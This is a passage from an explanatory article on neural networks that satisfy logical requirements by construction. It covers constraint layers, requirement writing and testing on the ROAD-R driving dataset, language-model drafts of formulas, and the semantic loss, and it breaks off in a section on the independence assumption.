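# Neural networks that satisfy logical requirements by construction

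## What it means to satisfy a requirement by construction

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function fits a set of examples. This tends to make the network accurate on average, but it does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. That is good enough for many uses, but in others some answers are unacceptable whatever the input. For example, a system that recommends combinations of medicines must never pair two with a known contraindication (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026, *CASPER*). Researchers in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with written logic, have developed ways to build such prohibitions into the network itself, so that no input can produce a forbidden answer.

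### From scores to outputs

A network that labels pictures produces scores, and a decision rule turns the scores into labels. When several labels can apply to the same picture, each has its own score between 0 and 1, and the rule is usually that a label applies if its score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. When exactly one value must apply, as with the colour of a car, the rule picks the value with the highest score. A network that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle, often needs no decision rule, because the number it computes is already the output.

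A requirement is a logical statement that every output must satisfy, and an output that satisfies all the requirements is admissible. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, define admissibility this way for a driving dataset with 41 labels, and a cut-down version of their rules will do as a running example. Suppose a network looks at one region of a street scene and scores three labels: Red 0.7, Green 0.6, TrafficLight 0.4. Three requirements apply:

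- if Red, then TrafficLight
- if Green, then TrafficLight
- not both Red and Green

At a threshold of 0.5, the output includes Red and Green but not TrafficLight, which breaks all three requirements.

### Requirements as clauses

Four connectives are enough to write these down. "Not A" (¬A) holds when A fails. "A and B" (A ∧ B) holds when both do. "A or B" (A ∨ B) holds when at least one does, so it includes the case of both. "If A then B" (A → B) fails in one case only, when A holds and B does not. If no red light is present, "if Red, then TrafficLight" holds automatically. It follows that A → B has exactly the same meaning as ¬A ∨ B, and "not both A and B" the same meaning as ¬A ∨ ¬B. The three requirements become:

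- ¬Red ∨ TrafficLight
- ¬Green ∨ TrafficLight
- ¬Red ∨ ¬Green

Each line is a clause, an "or" of statements that are either plain or negated. A set of clauses that must all hold is a formula in conjunctive normal form. Some requirements have to be rearranged into this form. Giunchiglia and colleagues give the example (¬A ∧ B) ∨ C, which is not a clause because it contains an "and", but is equivalent to the two clauses ¬A ∨ C and B ∨ C. Any formula built from yes-or-no statements with these connectives has an equivalent in conjunctive normal form. Many solvers, the programs that search for outputs satisfying a formula, take their input in this form.

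A clause can also be read as a prohibition. An output breaks a clause only when every part of it is false, so ¬Red ∨ TrafficLight forbids only Red without TrafficLight. Three yes-or-no labels give eight possible outputs, which the requirements divide as follows.

| Red | Green | TrafficLight | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none |
| no | no | yes | none |
| yes | no | yes | none |
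| no | yes | yes | none |
| yes | no | no | if Red, then TrafficLight |
| no | yes | no | if Green, then TrafficLight |
| yes | yes | yes | not both Red and Green |
| yes | yes | no | all three |

Four outputs are admissible: no label at all, TrafficLight only, Red with TrafficLight, and Green with TrafficLight. The network's raw prediction is the worst of the eight possible outputs, and it is not obvious what should replace it. Three of the four admissible outputs differ from the raw prediction in exactly two labels, so changing as few labels as possible still leaves a three-way tie. Much of the difference between methods is in how they choose among admissible outputs.

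### The guarantee

Write f_w(x) for the scores that a network with weights w computes from input x, and d for the decision rule. A guarantee by construction is a proof, from the network's structure alone, of this statement:

*for every input x and every weight setting w, the output d(f_w(x)) is admissible.*

Konathala and colleagues call a network compliant if, for every input, taking the highest-scoring value of each variable gives an output that satisfies the requirements. The guarantee in *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023), a method for numerical outputs in robotics, also covers the weights, since it holds "for any input and any network weights".

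Nobody can enumerate every input and every weight setting, so a proof that covers all of them usually relies on a constraint layer, a final layer C between an ordinary network (the base network) and the decision rule d. Whatever the input and the weights, the base network can only pass C a list of scores. It is therefore enough to prove that the output d(C(s)) is admissible for every possible list of scores s. This proof doesn't depend on the base network's size or weights, so it still holds after the network is retrained.

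A guarantee for yes-or-no labels depends on the decision rule, so it must either specify the threshold or hold for every threshold. With scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.8 yields no labels, which is admissible, but a threshold of 0.3 yields all three, which is not.

Some methods nearly meet this definition. *DeepSaDe* (2023) uses a solver to choose the weights of the output layer and ordinary training for the rest, so its guarantee covers only the weights the solver found. Other methods correct an output in repeated small steps. Zhao, Lee and colleagues class two of these as "asymptotic" in their *CAffNet* comparison (2026), because violations shrink towards zero. Whether a given output is exactly admissible depends on the number of steps and the error tolerance.

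At least one admissible output must also exist, because no layer can satisfy requirements that contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues assume in their theorem that every input has such an output.

Nor does admissible mean correct. A network that returned "no label" for every picture would satisfy all three traffic-light requirements perfectly and be useless.

### Guarantees already in common use

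People rarely think of the simplest guarantees of this kind as guarantees because they are so familiar. Most networks for yes-or-no labels end in a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw number the network computes. Since e^(−z) is positive for every z, the denominator is always greater than 1, which proves that the output lies between 0 and 1 for any input and any weights.

Softmax turns raw numbers into shares by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. For example, raw numbers 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares always sum to one, up to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because each is a part divided by the whole. If the shares must sum to *at most* one, the network can add a fourth raw number for "everything else" and leave its share out of the output. Tordesillas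 and colleagues list other examples, including the ReLU function, which guarantees that an output is never negative by replacing negative numbers with zero.

Softmax can also guarantee admissible outputs in the traffic-light example. The network treats the four admissible outputs as four classes, scores each one, and picks the highest, so it cannot produce any other output. But the number of classes can become too large. Giunchiglia (2022), in *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, describes a related technique that makes a separate class of every label combination in the training data, and notes that n labels can produce up to 2ⁿ classes. In the full driving dataset, the requirements rule out nearly all outputs, but almost five million remain admissible. A network with five million classes, most of them without training examples, would be impractical. The guarantee alone is easy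 to obtain, so the research problem is to obtain it without listing every admissible output, while keeping the predictions accurate.

### Testing, penalties and verification

Developers have three more familiar ways to deal with requirements, and each gives something weaker or something different.

One way to check a network against its requirements is to measure the violation rate, the share of predictions on a set of test inputs that break at least one requirement. A low rate on those inputs does not rule out violations on others. If 10,000 test pictures, drawn at random, produce no violations, the standard statistical calculation shows that the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 90,000 in an hour, and at that rate 27 of them would get an inadmissible output. The calculation also assumes that the pictures on the road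 resemble the ones in the test, which is the assumption most likely to fail when it matters. Ordinary networks also usually have violation rates far above zero. On the driving dataset, Giunchiglia and colleagues found that more than 90% of the predictions of six such networks broke a requirement.

Another approach is to add a penalty during training. Training reduces a number, the loss, that measures how badly the network fits the examples, and the developer adds a term to the loss that grows when outputs break requirements. The semantic loss is a well-known example. The network can learn from the penalty, and sometimes becomes more accurate. But training trades the penalty off against the fit to the data, and the penalty no longer applies once training ends, so nothing in the finished network prevents a violation on a new input. *DeepSaDe* points out that even a model that satisfies a requirement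 on all its training data may violate it on other inputs.

Verification is the serious alternative to satisfying a requirement by construction, because it also provides proofs. A verifier takes one finished network, a region of possible inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. In practice, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, it searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. Showing that none exists proves the property.

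Verifying a trained network differs from guaranteeing a requirement by construction in three ways. The proof covers only one setting of the weights, so retraining the network requires a new proof. If the proof fails, the developer has a counterexample but must still repair the network. Verification also becomes harder as networks grow. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge, although a network of that size is small by current standards.

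Satisfying requirements by construction has limits. The property verifiers study most is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture do not change its label. A layer that processes one list of scores at a time cannot enforce this property, which concerns how outputs at neighbouring inputs relate to each other. *DeepSaDe* adds that structural guarantees are typically available only for particular combinations of network and requirement. Construction also moves computational difficulty from the network to the logic, so the difficulty depends on how complicated the requirements are rather than on the size of the base network. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that deciding whether a set of clauses has any admissible output is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

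### A short history

Researchers were building logical rules into neural networks before deep learning. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), starts with KBANN, a 1989 system that turned if-then rules into a neural network, with known facts as input neurons and conclusions as output neurons. Training then adjusted the weights and often corrupted the rules. CIL²P, from 1999, could also handle rules that depend on each other in a circle. Rules in that period mostly went from features of the input to a conclusion. The survey suggests this was probably because people still built many classifiers by hand and already had such rules.

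More recent work focuses on rules that relate the outputs to one another. In 2014 Deng and colleagues built a network guaranteed to respect hierarchies ("if Red, then TrafficLight") and exclusions ("not both Red and Green"). C-HMCNN (2020) placed a constraint layer for hierarchies on top of an arbitrary base network and trained the two together. Its successor CCN (2021) accepted rules with several conditions, but each rule had to contain at least one label without a "not", so it could not express exclusions such as ¬Red ∨ ¬Green. *MultiplexNet* (2021) extended the guarantee to requirements that include arithmetic.

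### What changes with the kind of output

The definition of the guarantee is the same everywhere, but the layer that delivers it depends on what the network outputs.

For yes-or-no labels, a constraint layer can correct the base network's scores. Alternatively, the network can assign probabilities to whole combinations of labels and give every forbidden combination a probability of zero.

Variables with more than two values need a different notation, and using them sometimes removes a requirement. For example, one variable, Colour, with the values red, green and off, can replace the labels Red and Green. Picking the highest-scoring value then selects only one of the three, so "not both" always holds. The other two requirements become a single requirement that Colour is off or TrafficLight is yes. The same four outputs remain admissible. Konathala and colleagues write their requirements as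 clauses in which each part names a variable and the set of values it may take.

When the outputs are numbers, there are usually infinitely many admissible ones, so they cannot be listed. They form a region in space, and its shape determines what is feasible. Linear inequalities, such as "the shares sum to at most one", produce a region with flat sides and no gaps. Zhao and colleagues prove their guarantee for any number of linear inequalities, even when these change with the input. An "or" can split the region into separate pieces. For example, if a share must be either zero or at least 0.1, then 0 and 0.1 are admissible but 0.05 is not. A layer that moves an output smoothly towards the admissible region then needs a way to select one of the pieces.

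Requirements are harder to guarantee for text and other sequences because the model generates them step by step. A language model applies its decision rule at each step to pick one token (a word or a piece of one), but a requirement such as "every opened bracket closes" applies to the finished text. To guarantee that the text meets the requirement, the model must exclude, at every step, any token that would make it impossible to complete the text correctly.

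## Writing the requirements and testing them before training

A guarantee by construction covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, so the network can still break any rule that was left out. Mistaken requirements are enforced as strictly as correct ones, so the network can never give a correct answer that a rule wrongly forbids. Developers can find many of these errors before training, because logic software can examine a set of requirements without any network.

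### From a list of outputs to a list of clauses

The first step is to list everything the network outputs and define each item. ROAD-R, the driving dataset behind the traffic-light example, shows why the definitions matter. One of its requirements is that the labels Move and Move towards never apply to the same road user, which makes sense only once one knows that Move means moving across the flow of traffic.

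The next step is to state the rules in terms of the listed outputs. For a network that labels pictures, "a traffic light is never red and green at once" is a suitable requirement. "Drivers must stop at a red light" is not, because drivers sometimes run red lights and the network must be able to label those pictures correctly. A rule may also mention the input, as in "the dose is at most 2 mg per kilogram of body weight", but then it needs an extra test, described below.

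The rules then have to become clauses, or inequalities if they are about numbers. The word "only" is easy to translate backwards. "Only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross" becomes ¬WaitToCross ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist, which restricts who may wait but does not require any pedestrian to do so. "Exactly one of ten agent types" takes 46 clauses. One lists all ten types, and each of the other 45 forbids a pair of types from both being true. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) discusses models that predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk cannot fall as the period gets longer, which gives nine inequalities, from r₁ ≤ r₂ to r₉ ≤ r₁₀.

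One way to catch translation errors is to write the rules a second time as a short program and compare the two versions on every possible output. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for the formulas in its benchmark with at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possible outputs.

The last step is to remove redundant rules, which the others already imply. To test a rule, the developer gives a satisfiability solver all the other rules together with the negation of this one. If no output satisfies that combination, the rule is redundant. Removing it makes the list easier to review without changing the admissible outputs.

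### Testing the requirements

Four questions remain, and each has its own tool.

| Question | Tool | Answer for the three traffic-light rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does any output satisfy all the requirements? | satisfiability solver | yes, for example no label at all |
| Does every input leave at least one admissible output? | SMT solver | yes, because the rules do not mention the input |
| Do the labelled data obey the requirements? | a short program that checks every clause on every example | depends on the data |
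| How many outputs do the requirements exclude? | model counter | four of eight |

A satisfiability solver either finds an admissible output or proves that none exists. Requirements must pass this test, but they can pass it and still contain serious mistakes. Suppose someone reverses the first traffic-light rule and writes "if TrafficLight, then Red". The solver still finds an admissible output, since an output with no labels satisfies every rule. But Green now implies TrafficLight, which implies Red, which excludes Green, so the network could never report a green light. It is more useful to have the solver check, for each label, whether some admissible output contains it.

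The question about inputs arises only when the requirements mention the input. Suppose a dose must be at least 50 mg and at most 2 mg per kilogram of body weight. An adult can be given a dose that satisfies both rules, but the upper limit for a 20 kg child is 40 mg, so no dose is admissible. An SMT solver, a satisfiability solver that also handles arithmetic, can search for an input that has no admissible output. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes a generator of artificial learning tasks that runs this check with Z3 and discards any set of requirements that fails.

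Checking the labelled data against the requirements doesn't require a solver. If an example breaks a requirement, either the label or the requirement is wrong, and a person has to decide which. This check is good at finding rules that are too strict. For example, the first correctly labelled green light would violate the reversed rule above. The check cannot find a missing rule, because correct data satisfy an incomplete set of requirements as well as the complete one.

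A model counter can help find missing requirements. It computes how many outputs satisfy a formula, usually without listing them. If someone forgot "if Green, then TrafficLight", the count would be five instead of four. On a large problem nobody knows the right count in advance, but a surprisingly high count is a reason to look at some of the outputs the formula allows.

### The ROAD-R requirements

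ROAD-R adds requirements to an existing set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. People had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light in the videos and given it labels from a list of 41. Ten of the labels describe the type of agent (such as pedestrian, car or bus), 19 describe what the agent is doing or which colour a traffic light shows, and 12 describe where the agent is.

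Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first set of rules by hand, removed those that the others implied, and then kept only the rules that every label set in the dataset obeyed. They also checked for redundancy with the solver RELSAT. This left 243 requirements, already written as clauses. Of these, 214 rule out a pair of labels, such as "a traffic light cannot move away". Two contain no negated labels: every box must have at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Nearly all of the other 27 link actions to agents, as in "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

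RELSAT also counted 4,985,868 admissible outputs among the 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) possible ones. That is roughly one in 441,000, so a network that chose labels at random would almost never produce an admissible output.

The screening left at least one redundant rule in the published list. The rule that a car cannot show red follows from the rules that only traffic lights can show red and that a car is not a traffic light of either of the two kinds in the dataset. The redundancy does not affect any guarantee, but it causes a training penalty that adds up violations rule by rule to count the same mistake more than once.

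Some rules are missing on purpose. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because it describes how people ought to behave, not how they always do. They noted that it would require a richer logic with operators for notions such as "should". Enforcing it as a plain requirement would be dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any designated crossing. A network bound by the rule could not have labelled her both as crossing the road and as being away from a designated crossing.

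Giunchiglia and colleagues also omitted a true rule, that no road user can move towards the camera car and away from it at the same time. Some boxes in the dataset carry both labels because of annotation errors. The rule was dropped so that the requirements would agree with the data and the dataset would remain compatible with earlier work. As a result, a network that satisfies all 243 requirements can still report this impossible combination. Correcting the labels would have avoided that, but it would have changed a dataset that other researchers already used.

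A doubtful rule can also pass a check against the data. One ROAD-R requirement is "a cyclist cannot brake". The dataset defines braking as slowing down with the vehicle's brake lights lit, so the rule is defensible and no labelled cyclist violates it. But another requirement lists cyclists among the agents that can brake, which suggests that its writer understood braking more broadly. The two requirements are consistent, since together they mean that cyclists never brake, so a solver would not report a problem and only a person reading the list would notice it.

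### How six video networks did on ROAD-R

In 2022 Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video-recognition networks on the dataset without the requirements. The violation rate stayed above 90% at every threshold they tested from 0.1 to 0.9, and reached 99% at 0.9. The typical prediction broke about two requirements. All six networks sometimes reported a traffic light as both red and green. Accuracy did not reliably predict compliance. RCGRU, which carries a memory from frame to frame, was more accurate than the simpler C2D but broke more requirements.

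They then tried two ways of using the requirements, separately and together. The "constrained loss" models add a training penalty for each rule, based on fuzzy logic, which treats scores as degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, if Red scores 0.7 and Green scores 0.6, then in the product version of fuzzy logic both hold to degree 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The rule "not both Red and Green" is therefore true to degree 0.58, and the penalty is the remaining 0.42. Two other versions, named after Gödel and Łukasiewicz, give penalties of 0.6 and 0.3. The training program adds up the penalties for all 243 rules, multiplies the sum by a weight of 1, 10 or 100, and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

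The "constrained output" models are trained as usual, and a solver then changes each inadmissible prediction into an admissible one, which is called exact repair. The third group uses both the penalty and exact repair.

Frame mean average precision (frame mAP) measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. It scores how well the network finds each label in single frames, averaged over the labels. A predicted box counts only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half (at overlap 0.5) or three quarters (at overlap 0.75) of the area the two boxes cover together. The most accurate model was RCGRU with the Łukasiewicz penalty and repair.

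| Version of RCGRU | Frame mAP at overlap 0.5 | Frame mAP at overlap 0.75 | Always admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| base network | 30.78 | 15.98 | no |
| constrained loss | 31.78 | 17.26 | no |
| constrained output | 30.78 | 16.03 | yes |
| both | 31.81 | 17.27 | yes |

The penalty accounts for almost all the improvement in accuracy, but it did not significantly reduce the number of inadmissible predictions in any of the six networks. Only the repair guarantees that predictions satisfy the requirements. The repair did not lower accuracy as long as the solver took into account how reliable the network was on each label. When the solver instead changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell slightly for all six networks.

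The gains are small and inconsistent. With the Gödel penalty, RCGRU's score at overlap 0.5 dropped to 29.57, so the choice of fuzzy logic changed the score by more than the size of the gain. For one network, RCLSTM, every version of the penalty reduced accuracy at overlap 0.75. The published figures are the best over several penalty weights or thresholds and don't include the spread over repeated training runs. The experiment gives stronger support for the claim that these networks could be made fully compliant without losing accuracy than for the claim that requirements make networks more accurate.

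### Requirements as part of development

In a 2023 manifesto, Giunchiglia, Imrie and their co-authors argue that developers of machine-learning systems should write requirements before collecting data, as software engineers do before writing code. The usual process runs from data through model design, training and testing to deployment, and its main goal is high accuracy. In their "pyramid" process, the requirements come first and affect every later stage. Annotation software can restrict annotators to label combinations that the requirements allow, which would have prevented the errors that caused ROAD-R to lose a true rule. Designers can build the rules into the network, and testers can check each rule separately. When developers find a fault, they return first to the requirements and then to the data, which costs more the later they find it.

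One of their arguments is that the software controlling a car must deal with impossible reports anyway, such as a traffic light that is both red and green, so somebody has to write the rules down at some point. It is hard to see why the people who build the network should ignore those rules until then.

In their second example, Giunchiglia and colleagues used health records from UK Biobank, a large British study, to predict diabetes risk, training a separate model for each period from one to ten years. With logistic regression or random forests, two older statistical methods, about 20% of patients received at least one prediction of lower risk over a longer period than over a shorter one. With neural networks or a method called XGBoost, more than 99% did. The researchers concede that the direct harm here is probably limited.

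The manifesto is a position paper and does not compare projects that wrote requirements early with projects that did not. A journal reviewer pointed out that many existing descriptions of the development process already mention requirements, and asked what was new. Giunchiglia and colleagues responded by putting more emphasis on formally defined requirements, which a solver or a constraint layer needs.

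A more practical objection is that such rule sets are simple and take a lot of work to write. Buleshnyi and colleagues describe the ROAD-R constraints as very simple, mostly statements that one label includes or excludes another, and contrast them with the much richer formulas used in software verification. Exclusions between two labels make up 88% of the ROAD-R requirements. Simple rules are fine for a developer if they are the ones that matter, but they are more of a problem for researchers, because a method that works on ROAD-R may fail on harder logic.

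Giunchiglia and colleagues argue that writing 243 rules took negligible effort compared with annotating 22 videos by hand. This argument is convincing for a project that creates its own dataset, but less so for one that reuses existing labels or has nobody who can write logic.

### Drafts by language models

Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models could do the translation. They collected 18 tasks, including ROAD-R, and gave each model an English description of the rules and a complete list of the outputs with their meanings. The model had to produce a formula in conjunctive normal form, either directly or through a short program. If the result contained a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try again.

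Each draft was scored by counting outputs. Precision is the share of the outputs allowed by the draft that are truly admissible, and recall is the share of all truly admissible outputs that the draft allows. In the traffic-light example, a draft that omits "if Green, then TrafficLight" allows five outputs, including all four admissible ones, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. The draft with the reversed rule allows three outputs, two of them admissible, so its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

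The best of the 11 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reached an average F1 of 0.79 across prompts and output formats, though 8% of its drafts had syntax errors. The weakest model scored 0.04. Detailed descriptions raised the average over all models from 0.33 to 0.46. Asking for a program also helped. The best programming format averaged 0.58, compared with 0.36 for the standard file format that solvers read. On a separate set of puzzles whose English sentences already resemble clauses ("either Ben does not sign up, or Ana does not sign up"), gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96. All 11 models have freely downloadable weights and at most 117 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

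With the most favourable prompt and format, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas admitted exactly the right outputs. Its formula for ROAD-R, one of the two exceptions, admitted 3% more outputs in total than the true requirements, but also excluded some admissible ones. The other two models tested at this stage produced nothing usable for ROAD-R. The prompt included a long, precise English description of which agents can perform which actions and which pairs of labels exclude each other, so the model was translating rules that people had already worked out.

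Bortolotti and colleagues then trained predictors with the drafts, using a layer that assigns zero probability to every forbidden combination. On average, F1 on the prediction task was within 0.03 of the score with the correct formula. On ROAD-R it fell by 0.09, from 0.31. But it fell by about as much on two tasks whose drafts were exactly right, so the faulty draft may not be the cause.

A draft that is too strict prevents the predictor from giving some correct outputs. One small model's draft for a pattern-matching task admitted only 2% of the correct outputs, and no amount of training could have let the predictor give any of the others. Checking such a draft against the labelled data would reveal the error at once. A draft that is too loose leaves some requirements without a guarantee. In a task about finding the path with the lowest total weight across a grid, two models wrote drafts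 that admitted 1.75 times as many outputs as they should have. Both predictors still obeyed the true requirements on every test input, but they had learned the missing rules from examples, so nothing guaranteed that they would follow those rules on other inputs.

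## Penalising violations during training with the semantic loss

The simplest way to use a tested set of requirements is to leave the network as it is and add a penalty for violations to the training loss. The finished network runs as fast as one trained without the penalty, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy the requirements.

### From scores to a penalty

The semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced, treats each score as the probability that its label applies. It also treats the labels as independent, like separate coin tosses. The probability of a whole output is then a product with one factor per label: the score if the output contains the label, and one minus the score if it does not. With the scores from the running example (Red 0.7, Green 0.6, TrafficLight 0.4), the four admissible outputs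 have these probabilities:

| Admissible output | Not Red or Red | Not Green or Green | Not TrafficLight or TrafficLight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no label | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| TrafficLight only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.048 |
| Red with TrafficLight | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.112 |
| Green with TrafficLight | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.072 |

They add up to 0.304. Labels drawn at random with these probabilities would therefore form an admissible output about 30% of the time. The semantic loss is minus the natural logarithm of that sum, −ln 0.304 = 1.19. In general, for scores p₁ to pₙ,

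*semantic loss = −ln P, where P = Σ over admissible outputs of (Π pᵢ for labels present × Π (1 − pᵢ) for labels absent).*

The loss is zero when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches zero.

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. If t is the score for TrafficLight and the other two scores stay fixed, then P = 0.12 + 0.46t. The 0.12 is the probability that neither colour applies, which is admissible with or without a traffic light, and the 0.46 is the probability that exactly one colour applies, which is admissible only with one. Raising t from 0.4 to 0.5 raises P to 0.35 and lowers the loss to 1.05, so the gradient update raises the TrafficLight score. The same calculation shows that it lowers the scores for Red and Green. The penalty doesn't use the picture's correct labels, so the training program can apply it to unlabelled pictures too.

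Xu and colleagues justify the logarithm by proving that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant multiplier, that satisfies a set of axioms. Under one axiom, making the requirements stricter can never lower the penalty, so two formulas with the same meaning get the same penalty. Under another, the penalty for a requirement that fixes a single label equals the standard loss for a labelled example, which puts the two losses on the same scale. The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus w times the semantic loss, where the developer chooses the weight w.

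### Compiling the requirements into a circuit

The sum has four terms in the example. For ROAD-R it would have almost five million, each with 41 factors, and would have to be computed for every box at every training step. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that satisfy a formula is a standard problem called weighted model counting. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that it is #P-hard in general, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any formula. This is because, when every score is 0.5, each of the 2ⁿ outputs has the same probability, so P multiplied by 2ⁿ is the number of admissible outputs.

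Xu and colleagues do the hard part once, before training, by compiling the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" steps. The program then replaces each "and" with a multiplication and each "or" with an addition. A circuit for the traffic-light requirements looks like this, with the result at the top:

- or: 0.12 + 0.184 = 0.304
  - and: not Red 0.3 × not Green 0.4 = 0.12
  - and: TrafficLight 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.184
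    - or: 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46
      - and: Red 0.7 × not Green 0.4 = 0.28
      - and: not Red 0.3 × Green 0.6 = 0.18

The arithmetic is correct because the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. Decomposable means that the parts of an "and" never share a label, so the circuit can multiply their probabilities. Deterministic means that the branches of an "or" can never hold at the same time, so it can add their probabilities.

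The original clauses have neither property. Because they share labels, multiplying their separate probabilities of 0.58, 0.64 and 0.58 gives 0.215 instead of the correct 0.304. Within the clause ¬Red ∨ ¬Green, adding 0.3 and 0.4 gives 0.7 instead of 0.58, because the sum double-counts the case where neither colour applies.

Once the circuit is built, computing the loss takes time proportional to the circuit's size, and one more pass from top to bottom gives the gradient for every score. Xu and colleagues note that even for a simple rule such as "exactly one of n labels", the circuit reduces the work from about n² steps to about n.

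The size of the circuit depends on how the requirements connect the labels. This can be shown as a graph with a point for each label and a line between any two labels that appear in the same clause. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. A chain has treewidth 1, and a k by k grid has treewidth k. Standard compilation methods keep the circuit to roughly the number of labels times 2 to the power of the treewidth. The circuit can therefore grow exponentially when the treewidth rises with the number of labels, but it doesn't always, since "exactly one of n" joins every pair of labels and still has a small circuit.

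Circuits for rankings can get very large. A circuit that fills the positions one at a time needs a separate part for every set of items already placed, and n items have 2ⁿ such sets. Four items have 16 sets, and 20 items have about a million.

Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, avoid compilation because they consider it too computationally demanding for most practical tasks. Their method rounds every score to 0 or 1 and finds the broken clauses with matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors do quickly. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would leave training without a useful gradient, so the "straight-through" trick replaces that slope with 1 when computing the gradient. They report that the method scales much better than those that depend on circuits or solvers, but it still only penalises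 violations.

### Penalties built from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic also avoids compilation, by replacing each connective with an arithmetic operation. The product version multiplies the degrees of truth a and b for "and", as in the ROAD-R penalties, and uses a + b − ab for "or". The minimum version, also named after Gödel, takes the smaller degree for "and" and the larger for "or". Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for training networks on logical formulas, applies such operators directly to a network's scores. DL2, a training system from 2019, uses penalties instead of degrees of truth, adding them for "and" and multiplying them for "or". The amount of computation grows only with the length of the formula, which makes these methods attractive for large rule sets.

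The drawback is that the penalty depends on how the formula is written. In the product version, the rules "if Red, then TrafficLight" and "if Green, then TrafficLight" are true to degrees 0.58 and 0.64, so together they are true to degree 0.37 and the penalty is 0.63. The single rule "if Red or Green, then TrafficLight" is equivalent, but it is true to degree 0.47, so its penalty is 0.53. The semantic loss is 0.75 for both formulations.

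The minimum version gives both of these the same penalty, but it can give different penalties to other equivalent formulas. "Red" is true to degree 0.7, while the equivalent "Red and Green, or Red and not Green" is true to degree 0.6. The minimum version also gives training less information, because only one score at a time affects the result. For "not both Red and Green", training would change only Green's score.

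These differences can determine whether training works. Xu and colleagues tried two reasonable fuzzy versions of "exactly one of ten classes" on pictures of handwritten digits. One gave the same value for all scores, and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither provided a usable training signal.

### Why a lower penalty is not a guarantee

Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on two tasks with demanding requirements, using deliberately simple networks. In one, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. In the other, it had to predict how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others.

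| Task | Training | Single labels correct | Whole output correct | Output admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | ordinary loss | 85.91% | 5.62% | 6.99% |
| Paths | with semantic loss | 83.14% | 28.51% | 69.89% |
| Rankings | ordinary loss | 75.78% | 1.01% | 2.72% |
| Rankings | with semantic loss | 72.43% | 13.59% | 55.28% |

This effect is much larger than that of the fuzzy penalties on ROAD-R, which hardly changed the violation rate. Still, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings broke the requirements. The small drop in single-label accuracy shows that the penalty was competing with the ordinary loss.

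Violations remain partly because training minimises an average, which can be low even when the loss on one example is high. A mean semantic loss of 0.01 over 1,000 pictures is compatible with a loss of zero on 999 of them and 10 on the last, which would make an admissible output for that picture almost impossible. The penalty can also fade before the network has learned the rule. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, and since those labels obey the requirements, the semantic loss on the training examples is then close to zero. Xu and colleagues observed this when they trained with all the labels on the digit pictures. The penalty then has almost no further effect on training, even if the network still violates the requirements on new inputs.

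A low semantic loss on a picture doesn't guarantee that the output for that picture meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that ten labels never all apply at once, and the network scores each of them 0.6. The probability that all ten apply is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the semantic loss is also about 0.006. But every score is above the threshold of 0.5, so the decision rule picks all ten labels and the output breaks the requirement.

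### The independence problem

Treating the labels as independent has a further cost, which is easiest to see when exactly one of two labels must hold. With scores a and b, the probability of an admissible output is

*P = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.*

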